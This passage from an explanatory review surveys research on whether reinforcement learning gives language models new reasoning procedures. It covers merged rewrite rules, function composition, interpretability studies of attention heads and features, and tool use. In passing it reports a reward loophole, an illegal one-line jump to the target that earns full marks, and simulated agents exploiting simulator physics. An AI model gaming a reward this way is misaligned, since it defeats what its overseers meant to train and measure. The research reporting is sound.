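
If there is room for only three steps, the model can merge the last two and go straight from "bbqjg" to "b". It can also do the first two at once, because "imr" and "gd" don't overlap. The trained model learned to do both.

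Given 1,024 attempts at each of 80 test problems, the pretrained model solved 14, or 17.5 per cent. It solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems in both groups within 16 attempts.

The researchers used GRPO, which provides no training signal when every answer in a group fails, so the first rewards must have come mainly from easier problems. At first, training made the model better at single contractions. Merged rules became common later and overtook single ones at about iteration 12,500. The model then used a stable set of merged rules repeatedly.

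### Why imitation kept the bad shortcuts

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with rejection fine-tuning, in which the model also samples answers but learns to imitate the correct ones. Both methods used the same problems and sampled four answers to each. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model early on, then stopped helping. The model trained this way also took many invalid shortcuts, jumping to a shorter word that the rules don't allow.

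An invalid shortcut can occur in an answer that ends with the right letter, and imitation then copies it along with everything else. GRPO also uses the wrong answers. Take any feature of an answer, such as a particular shortcut. In a group of G answers with n correct, let k⁺ be the number of correct answers that contain the feature and k⁻ the number of wrong ones that do. Whether GRPO makes the feature more or less common depends on the sign of

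k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

GRPO makes a feature more or less likely depending on the fraction of correct answers that contain it minus the fraction of wrong answers that do. Suppose two of four answers are correct, and an invalid shortcut appears in one correct answer and both wrong ones. The difference is 1/2 − 2/2 = −0.5, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. Imitating the correct answers would still train the model on the shortcut, because one of them contains it. If a valid merged rule appears in both correct answers and neither wrong one, the difference is +1, and GRPO makes the rule more likely.

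This calculation leaves out some parts of GRPO, such as the limit on each update. Abdulsalam and colleagues also show that with unlimited samples and tiny updates, GRPO and imitation would push the model in the same direction. GRPO's advantage therefore comes from learning in small groups over many rounds, and it doesn't mean that imitation can never find merged rules.

The reward also had a loophole. A model could earn full marks by jumping illegally from the starting word to the target letter in one well-formatted line, and GRPO would reinforce this if it worked reliably. In these runs, the model mostly settled on valid rules anyway.

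### What pretraining had to supply

To find out what the base model needed, the researchers varied how often contractions occurred in the pretraining data. If a word allows three expansions and one contraction, a random choice picks the contraction 25 per cent of the time. Giving contractions four times the weight raises this to 57 per cent and produces longer runs of contractions, in which a word shrinks step by step.

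Models that had seen few contractions never reliably developed merged rules. The researchers then made a dataset with plenty of contractions but fewer long runs of them, and a model trained on it did little better. The model apparently had to see contractions follow one another, and not just know each rule separately, before reinforcement learning could compress them.

We can credit rewards with only part of the invention, because the base model had already learned the rules and seen how to apply several in a row. It lacked practice in applying several at once.

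### A test with Boolean circuits

In an artificial language, a merged rule is always the same string of letters, so a model could memorise it without learning a general operation. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore ran a similar test on Qwen3-4B, an existing language model. The model had to simplify Boolean circuits, which combine true-or-false inputs through gates such as AND, OR and XOR (true when exactly one input is true).

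The researchers replaced the gate names with meaningless tokens and fine-tuned the model to remove one gate at a time. Then they applied reinforcement learning with a limit of 128 tokens, which was too short for the harder circuits unless the model removed several gates in one step. Variable names changed from problem to problem.

The fine-tuned model solved 39 of the 40 circuits that fit the limit, but rarely solved a harder one even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 in the four harder groups, with 16 attempts each. All of these solutions used at least one valid merged step, and none relied on an invalid one.

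The table lists four merged steps that the fine-tuning examples never showed:

| Merged step | Did solving the training problems require it? | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) becomes X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) becomes X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) becomes X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X becomes X | No | 0 of 11 |

In the first three simplifications, the part in brackets always has the same value. For instance, Y XOR Y is always false, so it can be dropped. The model learned a reusable operation, which it extended to a third case that training hadn't required, but the operation's range was narrow, and the model never found the last simplification, which works differently.

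The control over earlier training is weaker here than in the artificial language. Qwen3-4B had probably been trained on a good deal of Boolean algebra, and hiding the gates' names may not have stopped it from using that knowledge once it had inferred what the gates did.

### Combining functions the model knows

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, studied a simpler way of building on existing skills. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 functions that change strings of letters, with meaningless names such as func_16. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the result of another. For example, deleting adjacent repeats from "aab" gives "ab", and writing "ab" three times gives "ababab".

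For the tests, they combined functions that they had left out of the second stage of training:

| Second stage of training | Accuracy with two functions | Accuracy with three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
| Imitating correct answers to two-function problems | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

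Training on pairs also raised accuracy on four-function problems from 1 to about 15 per cent. Before this training, the model failed mostly by ignoring the combination, for example by working out only one function. Afterwards it no longer did this, and its main errors were in the individual functions.

Yue and colleagues found that base models catch up with versions trained by reinforcement learning when both get many attempts. Yuan and colleagues saw the same result on easy problems, but on harder ones the gap widened with more attempts. On problems with five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier studies missed such gains because they used problems that base models could already solve.

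The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Training on strings raised accuracy with three numbers from about 17 to 35 per cent, but only in a model already fine-tuned on the basics of the game. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) applied reinforcement learning to Countdown itself. It found that models could solve longer problems and build forms of expression they hadn't seen in training, though they stayed weak at some lopsided forms.

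Abdulsalam and colleagues object that Llama's pretraining may already have taught it to combine functions. This is plausible, since program code often applies functions to the results of other functions. The first stage of fine-tuning used only single functions, so it might have suppressed this behavior, which reinforcement learning may then have restored.

### When composition fails to appear

Other experiments have found much less evidence that reinforcement learning builds new procedures. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning on separate maths skills usually failed when a problem needed two of them together. Yuan and colleagues reply that this training never rewarded combining skills, and their own model did no better after training on single functions alone.

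That reply doesn't work against Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), who did reward it in *Select and Improve*. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic with relabelled numbers, then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five linked problems. The model improved if its fine-tuning data had included chains of two, but otherwise it didn't improve at all, even though it could solve the individual problems.

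The two studies may have reached different results because their models differed in how often they succeeded at the start. Yuan and colleagues trained on the shortest possible combinations, which their model sometimes got right. Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with chains of at least three problems, and a model that had never seen a chain may have solved too few to learn from. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation. On problems with four string functions, accuracy stayed below 3 per cent with reinforcement learning alone, but reached about 40 per cent with fine-tuning on worked combinations and 50 per cent when reinforcement learning followed.

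Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested whether rewards could produce a method that fine-tuning had left out. Some of their problems are easiest to solve forwards, by carrying out the operations in order, and others backwards, by undoing them from a known result. Some models learned only one method from their fine-tuning examples and others learned both. The table gives accuracy on problems with six to nine steps:

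| Methods in the fine-tuning examples | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that could use both methods learned which one suited each problem. The backward-only model got much better at the problems that suit its method, but still solved only about 12 per cent of the others. Those correct answers gave it some rewards to learn from, yet it never learned to work forwards.

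This is the best evidence here against the idea that rewards readily create new methods, but the result may partly reflect short training. The runs lasted 500 to 1,000 steps, whereas merged rules took over in the artificial language only after about 12,500 iterations. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also set the penalty for drifting from the starting model 50 times higher than Abdulsalam and colleagues did. A longer run with a lower penalty would be a fairer test.

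### Getting better at single steps

A model might solve a new kind of problem without learning a new method, because improvements at each step multiply over a long solution. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five independent steps. If practice raises the chance of getting each step right from 30 to 70 per cent, the chance of solving the whole problem rises from 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400, to 0.7⁵, or about 1 in 6.

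To test this, Wang and colleagues invented four systems of symbols, each with its own arithmetic. In one, A counts as 0, B as 1 and so on, and sums wrap around after Z, so adding "A, C, Z" and "B, B, C" letter by letter gives "B, D, B". They used reinforcement learning to train models on single operations only, then tested them on problems with two to five operations.

Of the problems that the original models had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained models solved 22.6 per cent at least one time in eight, and they succeeded on those about 60 per cent of the time on average. The product of a model's accuracies on the individual steps predicted its accuracy on whole problems well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. But training made Llama and Gemma models worse at some individual steps they had already mastered.

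The explanation fits these results but not those of Yuan and colleagues. After practice on single functions, their model got about 90 per cent of them right. At that rate, three independent steps should all succeed 73 per cent of the time, but accuracy with three functions stayed near zero because the model often didn't try to combine them. Better steps seem to help only if the model has already learned to chain them. The models in Wang and colleagues' experiments may have learned this from ordinary arithmetic.

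Doing single steps better can't explain the merged rules either, because on the harder problems in the artificial language, a model that did every step perfectly would still run out of tokens. This makes the length limit useful for telling whether a model has found a shorter method or only does the old steps more reliably.

### Training for longer on ordinary problems

In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at NVIDIA argued that reinforcement learning can expand what a model can solve if training runs long enough. Their method, also called ProRL, is a version of GRPO with changes meant to keep the model trying varied answers during long training. Like DeepSeek in training R1-Zero, they periodically replaced the reference model with a newer copy of the model being trained. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that already reasoned at length because DeepSeek had distilled it from R1.

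Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared ProRL models with that starting model, question by question. Four of them had also worked on ProRL. They allowed between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question, depending on the test. For the second ProRL model, the results were:

| Who solved the question at least once? | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both models | 2,388 |
| Only the ProRL model | 48 |
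| Only the starting model | 175 |
| Neither | 793 |

The ProRL model lost more than three questions for each one it gained. Some of these changes must be due to luck, because a question that a model solves once in 4,096 attempts on average has a 37 per cent chance of going unsolved in any given 4,096. But luck alone shouldn't produce so many more losses than gains.

Training still made a large practical difference. On one set of graph-colouring puzzles, in which connected points need different colours, it raised accuracy on a single attempt from 12 to 96 per cent. Yet the models before and after training both solved every puzzle when they had 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, an earlier ProRL model stayed ahead of its base model even at the largest number of attempts, so training may have expanded the range of problems it could solve.

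*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that reinforcement learning first narrows the range of problems a model can solve and later widens it. Wu and colleagues saw the opposite order on two maths benchmarks, where the model could solve more problems partway through training than at the start, but fewer by the end. Longer training alone evidently doesn't ensure that a model keeps its gains.

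### Was the merged rule really new?

The rule "bae → a" was a new procedure, though it contained no information about the language beyond the two rules it merged. Merged rules made solutions short enough to fit in 256 tokens when they otherwise wouldn't, much as lemmas make some mathematical proofs short enough to be practical without adding anything to the axioms.

The length limit raises a more serious doubt. The researchers chose a limit too short for the base model to solve the harder problems one rule at a time, which was the only method it had learned. With more room, it might have solved many of them that way, and merging rules would have had little advantage. Reinforcement learning found a shortcut under heavy pressure to be brief, whereas R1-Zero's training allowed answers more than a hundred times as long, and its answers grew longer during training. The experiment is therefore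 better evidence that rewards can build new procedures than that they did so in R1-Zero.

It is also impossible to show that the base model could never have found the merged rules because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a language model normally gives every possible continuation a probability above zero. The base model failed in all 32,768 attempts at the two hardest groups, so its average success rate on them was probably below about 1 in 11,000.

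To judge whether training added an ability, we have to choose how many failed attempts count as not having it. Without a cut-off, any tiny probability of producing a correct solution would count as having the ability, and as Yue and colleagues concede, even random tokens would eventually form one. With a cut-off of 1,024 attempts, reinforcement learning gave this small model an ability it didn't have before.

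## What changes inside a model trained to reason?

Abdulsalam and colleagues found merged rules that were new in their model's written steps, but we can't tell from those steps how the network produces them. The model could have formed new internal parts, as language models form induction heads during pretraining, or learned to use its old parts differently. To find out, researchers have to compare a model's internals before and after reasoning training.

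Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) report in *Thinking Sparks!* that reasoning training makes new specialised attention heads emerge. Their main comparisons start from the Instruct versions of Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Alibaba had already fine-tuned these models, so any new head is new relative to a fine-tuned model, not a base model.

### Finding a circuit

A circuit is a part of the network that accounts for a particular behaviour. Park and colleagues treat the model as a web of attention heads and feed-forward networks, each sending its output to the layers above. They look for the connections that matter most when the model begins to reason.

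The method needs two versions of a text. For the trained model, the "clean" version is a problem followed by the opening of a reasoning model's answer, such as "Okay, so I have this problem". The "corrupted" version is the same problem followed by the opening of an ordinary answer, such as "To determine the molecular". For the original model, the researchers swapped the two. They scored the connection from component u to component v with

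score(u → v) = (u's output on clean text − u's output on corrupted text) · average of ∂L/∂(input to v)

L measures how far the model's predictions are from those it makes on the clean text. The researchers turn the corrupted text into the clean one in several steps and average L's gradient over those steps. Suppose u's output is two numbers that differ by 2 and −1 between the texts, and the average gradients are 0.3 and 0.1. The score is then 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. A connection scores highly if its sender's output differs between the two texts and its receiver passes that difference on to the prediction.

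Park and colleagues kept the 5,000 highest-scoring connections and then filtered out the weaker ones. They call a head emergent if it belongs to the trained model's circuit but not to the original model's. A head could therefore count as emergent even if its role hardly changed, because it narrowly missed the cutoff before training and narrowly passed it afterwards.

### Heads that stay and heads that go

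The original 1.5-billion-parameter model had 56 heads in its circuit for AIME 2024 problems. Each kind of training added some:

| Training | New heads in the circuit |
|---|---|
| Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 32 |
| SFT on reasoning traces | 34 |
| GRPO on the same collection of maths problems | 19 |
| GRPO on easier school maths | 20 |

The distilled model also kept about two-thirds of the original heads and all of the feed-forward networks, so training had mostly added to the old circuit.

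The researchers rebuilt the circuits every 100 training steps to see when heads joined. With SFT, about half of the new heads had joined by step 100, and most stayed until the end. With GRPO, the number of new heads rose and fell with the reward, and many that joined early later dropped out. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search, in which GRPO adds heads provisionally and keeps only those that help increase the reward.

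There are simpler explanations. If a head's score is close to the cut-off, small changes anywhere in the network will move it in and out of the circuit. The main GRPO run also used a learning rate 40 times lower than the SFT run's, so it may have produced fewer lasting heads partly because its updates were smaller. The contrast between GRPO and SFT was also weaker in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, where GRPO activated many more heads after step 500 and the pattern looked more like SFT's. Park and colleagues suggest that Llama needed broader changes because it started out worse at maths, but they describe this as a correlation.

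They connect GRPO's small number of heads with an earlier paper by Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), "Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models." That would fit the view that rewards mostly adjust what a model already has. But we can't tell whether a mechanism is new from the number of changed parameters, since a small change could connect two old parts in a way the model had never used.

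### Different text, different circuit

Park and colleagues also studied Qwen3-8B, which has a thinking mode that the prompt template switches on or off. They found no heads that belonged only to the thinking mode. With thinking off, the circuit had many more heads, which they interpret as the model compensating for the missing reasoning.

The parameters are the same in both modes, so the difference in which heads appeared in the circuit comes from the text, not from training. This is a problem for the main comparison, because the original and trained models differed in both clean text and parameters. Some of the emergent heads might have appeared in the original model's circuit too if its clean text had been "Okay, so I have this problem". That is a serious possibility, because such an opening can make a model reason at length even if it hasn't been trained to. Running both models on both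 texts would show how much of the difference comes from training.

### Removing the new heads

To find out whether the new heads matter, Park and colleagues set the output of between five and ten of them to zero in the distilled models. For comparison, they removed heads that belonged only to the original model's circuit, and heads from a circuit for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent on two years of the AIME and on the AMC, an easier competition:

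| Model and heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters: none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 66.2 |
| Emergent heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 59.0 |
| Original-only heads | 30.0 | 23.3 | 53.0 |
| TriviaQA heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion parameters: none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 81.9 |
| Emergent heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 78.3 |
| Original-only heads | 53.3 | 43.3 | 83.1 |
| TriviaQA heads | 50.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

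Park and colleagues cite the fall in AIME score from 30.0 to 26.6 as evidence that the emergent heads contribute to reasoning. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so this is a difference of one problem. If a model had a 30 per cent chance of solving each problem, luck alone would typically move its score by about 8 points. The score fell by three problems on the 2025 exam, but on the AMC the small model lost more when the researchers removed the original-only heads instead.

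In the larger model, removing the emergent heads raised the AIME 2024 score by four problems. Park and colleagues conclude that some new heads may be unimportant or may even confuse the model. They could be right, but all three removals raised that score by three or four problems, so the improvement isn't evidence about the emergent heads in particular.

The researchers found the TriviaQA heads with general-knowledge questions, but removing them destroyed the small model's ability to do maths. Those heads probably support something the model needs for every task. A large drop in a task's score after removing a head therefore doesn't mean that the head specialises in that task.

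Setting a head's output to zero is also a harsh test, because part of that output may be nearly the same for every text, and later layers may have come to depend on it. Researchers can keep this constant part by replacing the output with its average. In a preliminary test on the AMC, doing this to five emergent heads lowered accuracy from about 60 to about 50 per cent, as did doing it to five original heads. Park and colleagues chose zeroing partly because using averages distinguished the two groups so poorly, and they claim only that a large drop in accuracy means the model needs the heads as measured by complete removal.

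Removing a few of the heads from the SFT run had a much larger effect, reducing accuracy on MATH problems from 56.0 to 0.1 per cent. But 56.0 per cent is the original model's score before SFT, so the researchers seem to have removed the heads from that model. If so, the original model already depended on these heads, which contradicts the paper's description of emergent heads as negligible before training.

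They also scaled the output of heads in the original model, using heads identified from GRPO training on school maths. Halving the output lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 13.3 to 3.3 per cent and raised it on MATH from 56 to 63 per cent. Increasing the output by 30 per cent also lowered AIME accuracy to 3.3 per cent and raised MATH accuracy to 60 per cent. Both changes moved the scores in the same directions, which would be unexpected if these heads simply helped with AIME problems and hindered easier ones.

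None of this rules out new heads, but the evidence for them is much weaker than the evidence for induction heads. Olsson and colleagues could explain each step an induction head performs and predict the result on random text, while Park and colleagues list heads without a comparable account of what each one computes. Park and colleagues also cite research linking particular heads to checking and backtracking, and a study by Prakash and colleagues (2024) in which fine-tuning a model to keep track of objects mainly strengthened mechanisms it already had. They suspect that the result depends on the task and the kind of training.

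### From heads to features

A single head can serve several functions, so some researchers look for smaller units. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to express a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few "features" chosen from thousands. Researchers then guess what each feature represents by looking at the tokens that activate it most strongly.

Two autoencoders trained separately number their features differently, so feature 500 before reinforcement learning may have nothing to do with feature 500 afterwards. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoided this problem by training one autoencoder on a mixture of activity from the original model and all its later versions. They could then measure how a feature's average activity changed during training:

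drift = average activity at the end − average activity at the start

They applied this to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct while it learned maths through GRPO. Most of the change was gradual and involved about ten features. The largest drift in layer 27, near the output, was almost five times the largest in layer 6. The features that became more active responded to arithmetic signs, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the starts of new steps. Features for the things and units mentioned in a problem became less active.

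These changes suggest that the model had mainly learned a layout. To check, Du and colleagues graded answers in two ways. The strict score counted a right answer only if it was inside the tags the model had learned to use in training, while the lenient score ignored the tags. Short training raised the strict score much more than the lenient one, so many of the apparent gains came from answers the model could already work out but hadn't formatted correctly.

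The researchers then tried to produce the same improvement without training. They added the directions of the strengthened features to the original model's activity in layer 27:

new activity = old activity + α · (sum of the feature directions)

The effect grew with α up to a point and then declined. With α at 10, the results were close to those of reinforcement learning:

| | Right answer with the tags | Tags used, right or wrong |
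|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 53.3% |
| Original model with features added | 19.2% | 60.0% |

Random directions didn't produce the same peak. This is good causal evidence about the format, because changing the features produced the expected behaviour. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because features so close to the output can directly make line breaks and arithmetic signs more likely. By these figures, the added features recovered more than the whole gain in the strict score, so the "around 80%" in the paper's abstract presumably refers to another measure.

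Du and colleagues found signs of a change in reasoning when they trained for longer. The lenient score rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent over 2,000 further steps. About 86 per cent of the feature strengthening had happened in the first 50 steps, but reasoning improved slowly.

They also identified a small set of features related to arithmetic. Removing these features lowered maths accuracy substantially, while removing matched sets of format features or random features had little effect. But adding the arithmetic features to the original model recovered only a small part of the gain from reinforcement learning. The researchers think that adding a fixed direction can't reproduce reasoning because reasoning depends on a computation that the model keeps up over many steps. This limits what we can conclude from the layout experiment. Adding a fixed direction can switch on a format, but the improvement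 in reasoning seems to need something else, which the study doesn't identify.

The method may also miss changes partway through a solution. Du and colleagues trained their autoencoder on activity at the last token of the prompt, before the model began to answer. A feature that becomes active only when the model detects a mistake might not appear in that data.

### Thirteen features that start near zero

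*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning built 13 features "from scratch" in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The researchers trained the model on competition problems using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and tracked 24,576 features in layer 16 across 29 saved versions of the model. The 13 features started near zero and rose steadily.

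They describe four of the 13. One responds to the phrase "The final answer is", and another to the openings of planned steps, such as "Identify the condition". A third responds to "we can write" before a new equation, and the fourth to words such as "using" and "start". All four respond to stock phrases in written solutions, so they look rather like the layout features that Du and colleagues found. Park and colleagues cite Ma and colleagues (2026), who warn that many supposed reasoning features may only track words that are common in reasoning text.

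What started near zero was a score for how closely a feature is tied to reasoning, which differs from its activity:

score = (feature's share of all activity on reasoning words) · Hᵅ − (its share on other words)

H is between 0 and 1 and is higher if the feature responds to many kinds of reasoning words, while α sets how much H affects the score. If a feature with H = 1 accounts for 0.2 per cent of the activity on reasoning words and 0.2 per cent on other words, its score is zero, even though it is active on both. A rising score could therefore mean that an existing feature became more selective.

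The evidence for a starting point of zero has other gaps. The first saved version comes from step 2 of training, so the curves don't include the original model. The researchers also trained their autoencoder only on the final version, so it is better suited to describing that version than earlier ones. With so many features, some could rise by chance, and Barez and colleagues list instability across random seeds as a known problem of sparse autoencoders. A second training run would help show whether the same features reappear.

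The most useful part of the study compares problems of different difficulty. The researchers sampled eight answers to each problem before training and sorted the problems by how many were right. They then trained a separate model on each group and counted the features that emerged only there:

| Training problems | Features that emerged only in this group | Average accuracy on five maths tests |
|---|---|---|
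| Easy: all eight answers right | 5 | 33.6% |
| Medium: some right | 4 | 38.1% |
| Hard: none right | 35 | 31.9% |

The original model averaged 30.9 per cent. The hard problems produced by far the most new features but the smallest improvement, so more new features doesn't mean better reasoning. The researchers interpret five of the 35, linking them to operations such as drawing an implication or introducing an assumption, and think the rest are most likely statistical artefacts. They also found that training on hard problems weakened many existing reasoning features.

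The researchers also tested whether reasoning features are useful by building them into the training. Their method gave more weight to tokens that came before large changes in these features, and ranked answers by feature activity when the answers in a group were all right or all wrong. Average accuracy rose to 38.4 per cent, compared with 36.7 per cent for ordinary training on all the problems. Two additional AIME problems account for most of that difference. The method used reasoning features in general, so the result provides little evidence about the 13. The researchers also didn't remove those 13 to see what the model could no longer do.

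The two feature studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that training strengthened features tied to the wording and layout of a solution, but they differ on whether any of these features were new. Du and colleagues' comparison is more reliable because only they included the original model when training their autoencoder. However, they looked mainly at a late layer, so they could have missed new features in the middle of the network.

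### How to recognise a new mechanism

Krakauer and colleagues want a compact internal description that predicts behaviour, and Barez and colleagues report growing calls for reproducible, falsifiable claims about a model's internals. A list of heads or features that became more active doesn't meet either standard. Researchers would also have to say what the new parts compute and predict how changing them would affect the model's behaviour.

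The invented language of Abdulsalam and colleagues would be a good place to try, because its model is small enough to train again from many seeds. For the merged rule "bae → a", which combines "ae → c" and "bc → a", a convincing experiment could go like this:

1. Give the models from before and after reinforcement learning exactly the same text, and find the components that carry out each of the three rules.
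2. Ablate the components for the merged rule in the trained model, and check that it loses this rule but keeps the single ones. Removing equally many random components from the same layers should do much less.
3. Copy the trained components into the earlier model, and see whether it begins to use the merged rule.
4. Repeat all this with other merged rules and other seeds.

The third step might fail even if the mechanism is new, because the transplanted parts may depend on changes elsewhere in the network. The second step could reveal more if researchers also ran it in reverse, by ablating the components for "bc → a". If the merged rule then failed too, the trained model would probably be running its two old rules in successive layers without writing down the intermediate result. If the merged rule still worked, reinforcement learning would have built a separate way to get from "bae" to "a".

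## Is tool use discovered or taught?

A model can reason and correct itself using only its own text. To use a tool, it also needs software that somebody has written, so people always design part of the behaviour. We can see which parts they leave to training by breaking a tool call into steps. Suppose a model with access to a Python interpreter has to add up the first 50 prime numbers.

| Part of the call | In this example | Who supplies it |
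|---|---|---|
| Knowing that the tool exists | The model treats the interpreter as available | People, through the prompt or example answers |
| Writing a valid call | It writes a working program in the agreed format | People set the format, and training provides the ability to write code |
| Stopping for the result | It writes nothing more until the program has run | People, who write software that interrupts the model |
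| Using the result | It takes the interpreter's 5,117 as the answer | Training |
| Deciding when to call | It writes a program instead of adding the numbers itself | Training, though prompts and examples often push the model towards the tool |

A model can learn to use tools during training in two ways. People can teach it by giving it examples to imitate, or it can discover tool use by trying things out and repeating what earns a reward.

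### Hide-and-seek

The clearest case of discovery involves simulated game players, not a language model. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which the players learned hide-and-seek by reinforcement learning. The hiders got a reward of 1 if they were all hidden and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the opposite. Players also lost 10 points for straying too far from the play area. The seekers couldn't move for the first 40 per cent of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

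No reward depended on touching an object, but both teams learned to use the boxes and ramps in the play area:

| Strategy | Approximate number of games before it appeared |
|---|---|
| Hiders run away and seekers chase them | Few |
| Hiders build a shelter from boxes and lock the boxes in place | 25 million |
| Seekers use a ramp to get over the shelter's walls | 100 million |
| Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | 110 million |
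| Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter | 380 million |
| Hiders lock every box before they build | Later still |

Each new strategy gave the other team a new problem to solve. Baker and colleagues had expected locking the ramps to be the last stage, so they were surprised when players rode on a box. Players could do this because the simulator let them push themselves along even when they were off the ground, and a box they had grabbed moved with them.

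The researchers had provided much of what tool use required. They supplied two ramps and between three and nine movable boxes, and gave the players the positions of any objects in view. Grabbing and locking were each a single on-or-off action, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. When the researchers varied the layout less from game to game, fewer strategies appeared. Giving each player a separate lock, instead of one for the team, greatly increased the training needed.

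This kind of discovery is harder for a language model because tool calls are more complex than the players' actions. A player acting at random will often grab a box, but a program needs many tokens in the right order. If a call needed 20 particular tokens from a list of 100,000, a model choosing at random would have a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of writing it. A language model therefore has to learn most of what goes into a call before rewards can make it more likely to write one.

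### Toolformer

Earlier methods for teaching language models to use tools mostly needed large amounts of human annotation or worked only for particular tasks. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, needed only a few hand-written examples for each tool. They started with GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, and went through four steps:

1. They showed the model the examples and had it insert possible calls into ordinary web text.
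2. They ran each call to get its result.
3. They kept a call only if its result made the next words easier to predict.
4. They fine-tuned the model on the text with the remaining calls in it.

The test in the third step was

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

L⁺ is the model's average loss on the next five tokens when it is given the call and its result, with nearer tokens weighted more heavily. L⁻ is the lower of two losses on the same tokens, one without the call and one with the call but no result. When the threshold τ was 1, the result had to make those tokens typically about 2.7 times as probable. At that setting, 60,974 examples with Wikipedia searches passed, but only 994 with calculations did.

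After fine-tuning, the model could insert a calculator call for 400/1400 just before it wrote "29%". It learned to make useful calls from the prediction loss, without any reward for right answers. But Schick and colleagues also influenced when the model made calls. In their tests, the software started a call whenever the opening marker was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, even if it wasn't the most likely. On one set of factual questions, the model then called a question-answering tool 98.1 per cent of the time. That figure partly reflects the setting, so it doesn't show how often the model would have called the tool without it.

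### Examples first, rewards second

In *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), researchers at ByteDance taught tool use with examples and then refined it with rewards. They collected written solutions to maths problems and replaced manual calculations with code and its results. They discarded any example that ended with a wrong answer and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the rest. During reinforcement learning, the model could run code while it answered, and the reward depended only on the final answer.

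| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original Instruct model | 26.7% | Not reported |
| Curated examples of code use | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with text only | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Curated examples, then reinforcement learning with the interpreter | 67.0% | 49.3% |

The examples alone raised the 2024 score about as much as a full course of text-only training, and reinforcement learning then added another 26 points. By the end, nearly 98 per cent of answers contained code, the programs were almost five times as long as before, and the first code came earlier in the answer. The average answer shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000. R1-Zero's answers had grown under a similar reward, but it had to write out its calculations, and a few lines of code can replace pages of arithmetic.

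The model also learned to repair its code. In one answer, the interpreter reported that a function called "greedy" was not defined. The model wrote, "Oops, the functions need to be defined in the same scope", and then produced a version that ran. Feng and colleagues call this an "aha moment" and point out that they had no training data specifically for correcting code.

This is weaker evidence of self-correction than it seems, because the interpreter's error message had already identified the problem. In the tests with planted errors on OLMo 2, much of the difficulty was in noticing the error, which the interpreter did here. The model also had a general habit of revising before reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues print an answer from before that training that already contains "Wait, no", followed by a fresh calculation. The model may then have learned, without examples, to apply this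 habit to error messages.

*R1-Code-Interpreter* (2025) also combines supervised examples with reinforcement learning. Neither recipe can show whether a model would have started using the interpreter on its own.

### Starting from a base model

Three other experiments left out the examples and went straight to reinforcement learning:

| Experiment | Starting model | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
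| ToRL | Qwen2.5-Math, a base model specialised in maths | An interpreter and a prompt that asks for programs |
| ZeroTIR | Qwen2.5, a general base model | An interpreter, a limit on calls and a notice when the limit is reached |
| SimpleTIR | Qwen2.5, a general base model | An interpreter, a ready-made function for giving the final answer and a filter for failed attempts |

In *ToRL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) prompted the model to "integrate natural language reasoning with programs", so it didn't have to discover that it could use code. The share of answers with code rose from 40 to 80 per cent in the first 100 training steps. The share of programs that ran without errors also grew. By default, they rewarded only the final answer. Adding a penalty for code that didn't run failed to improve the results, and they suspect that it encouraged the model to write overly simple programs.

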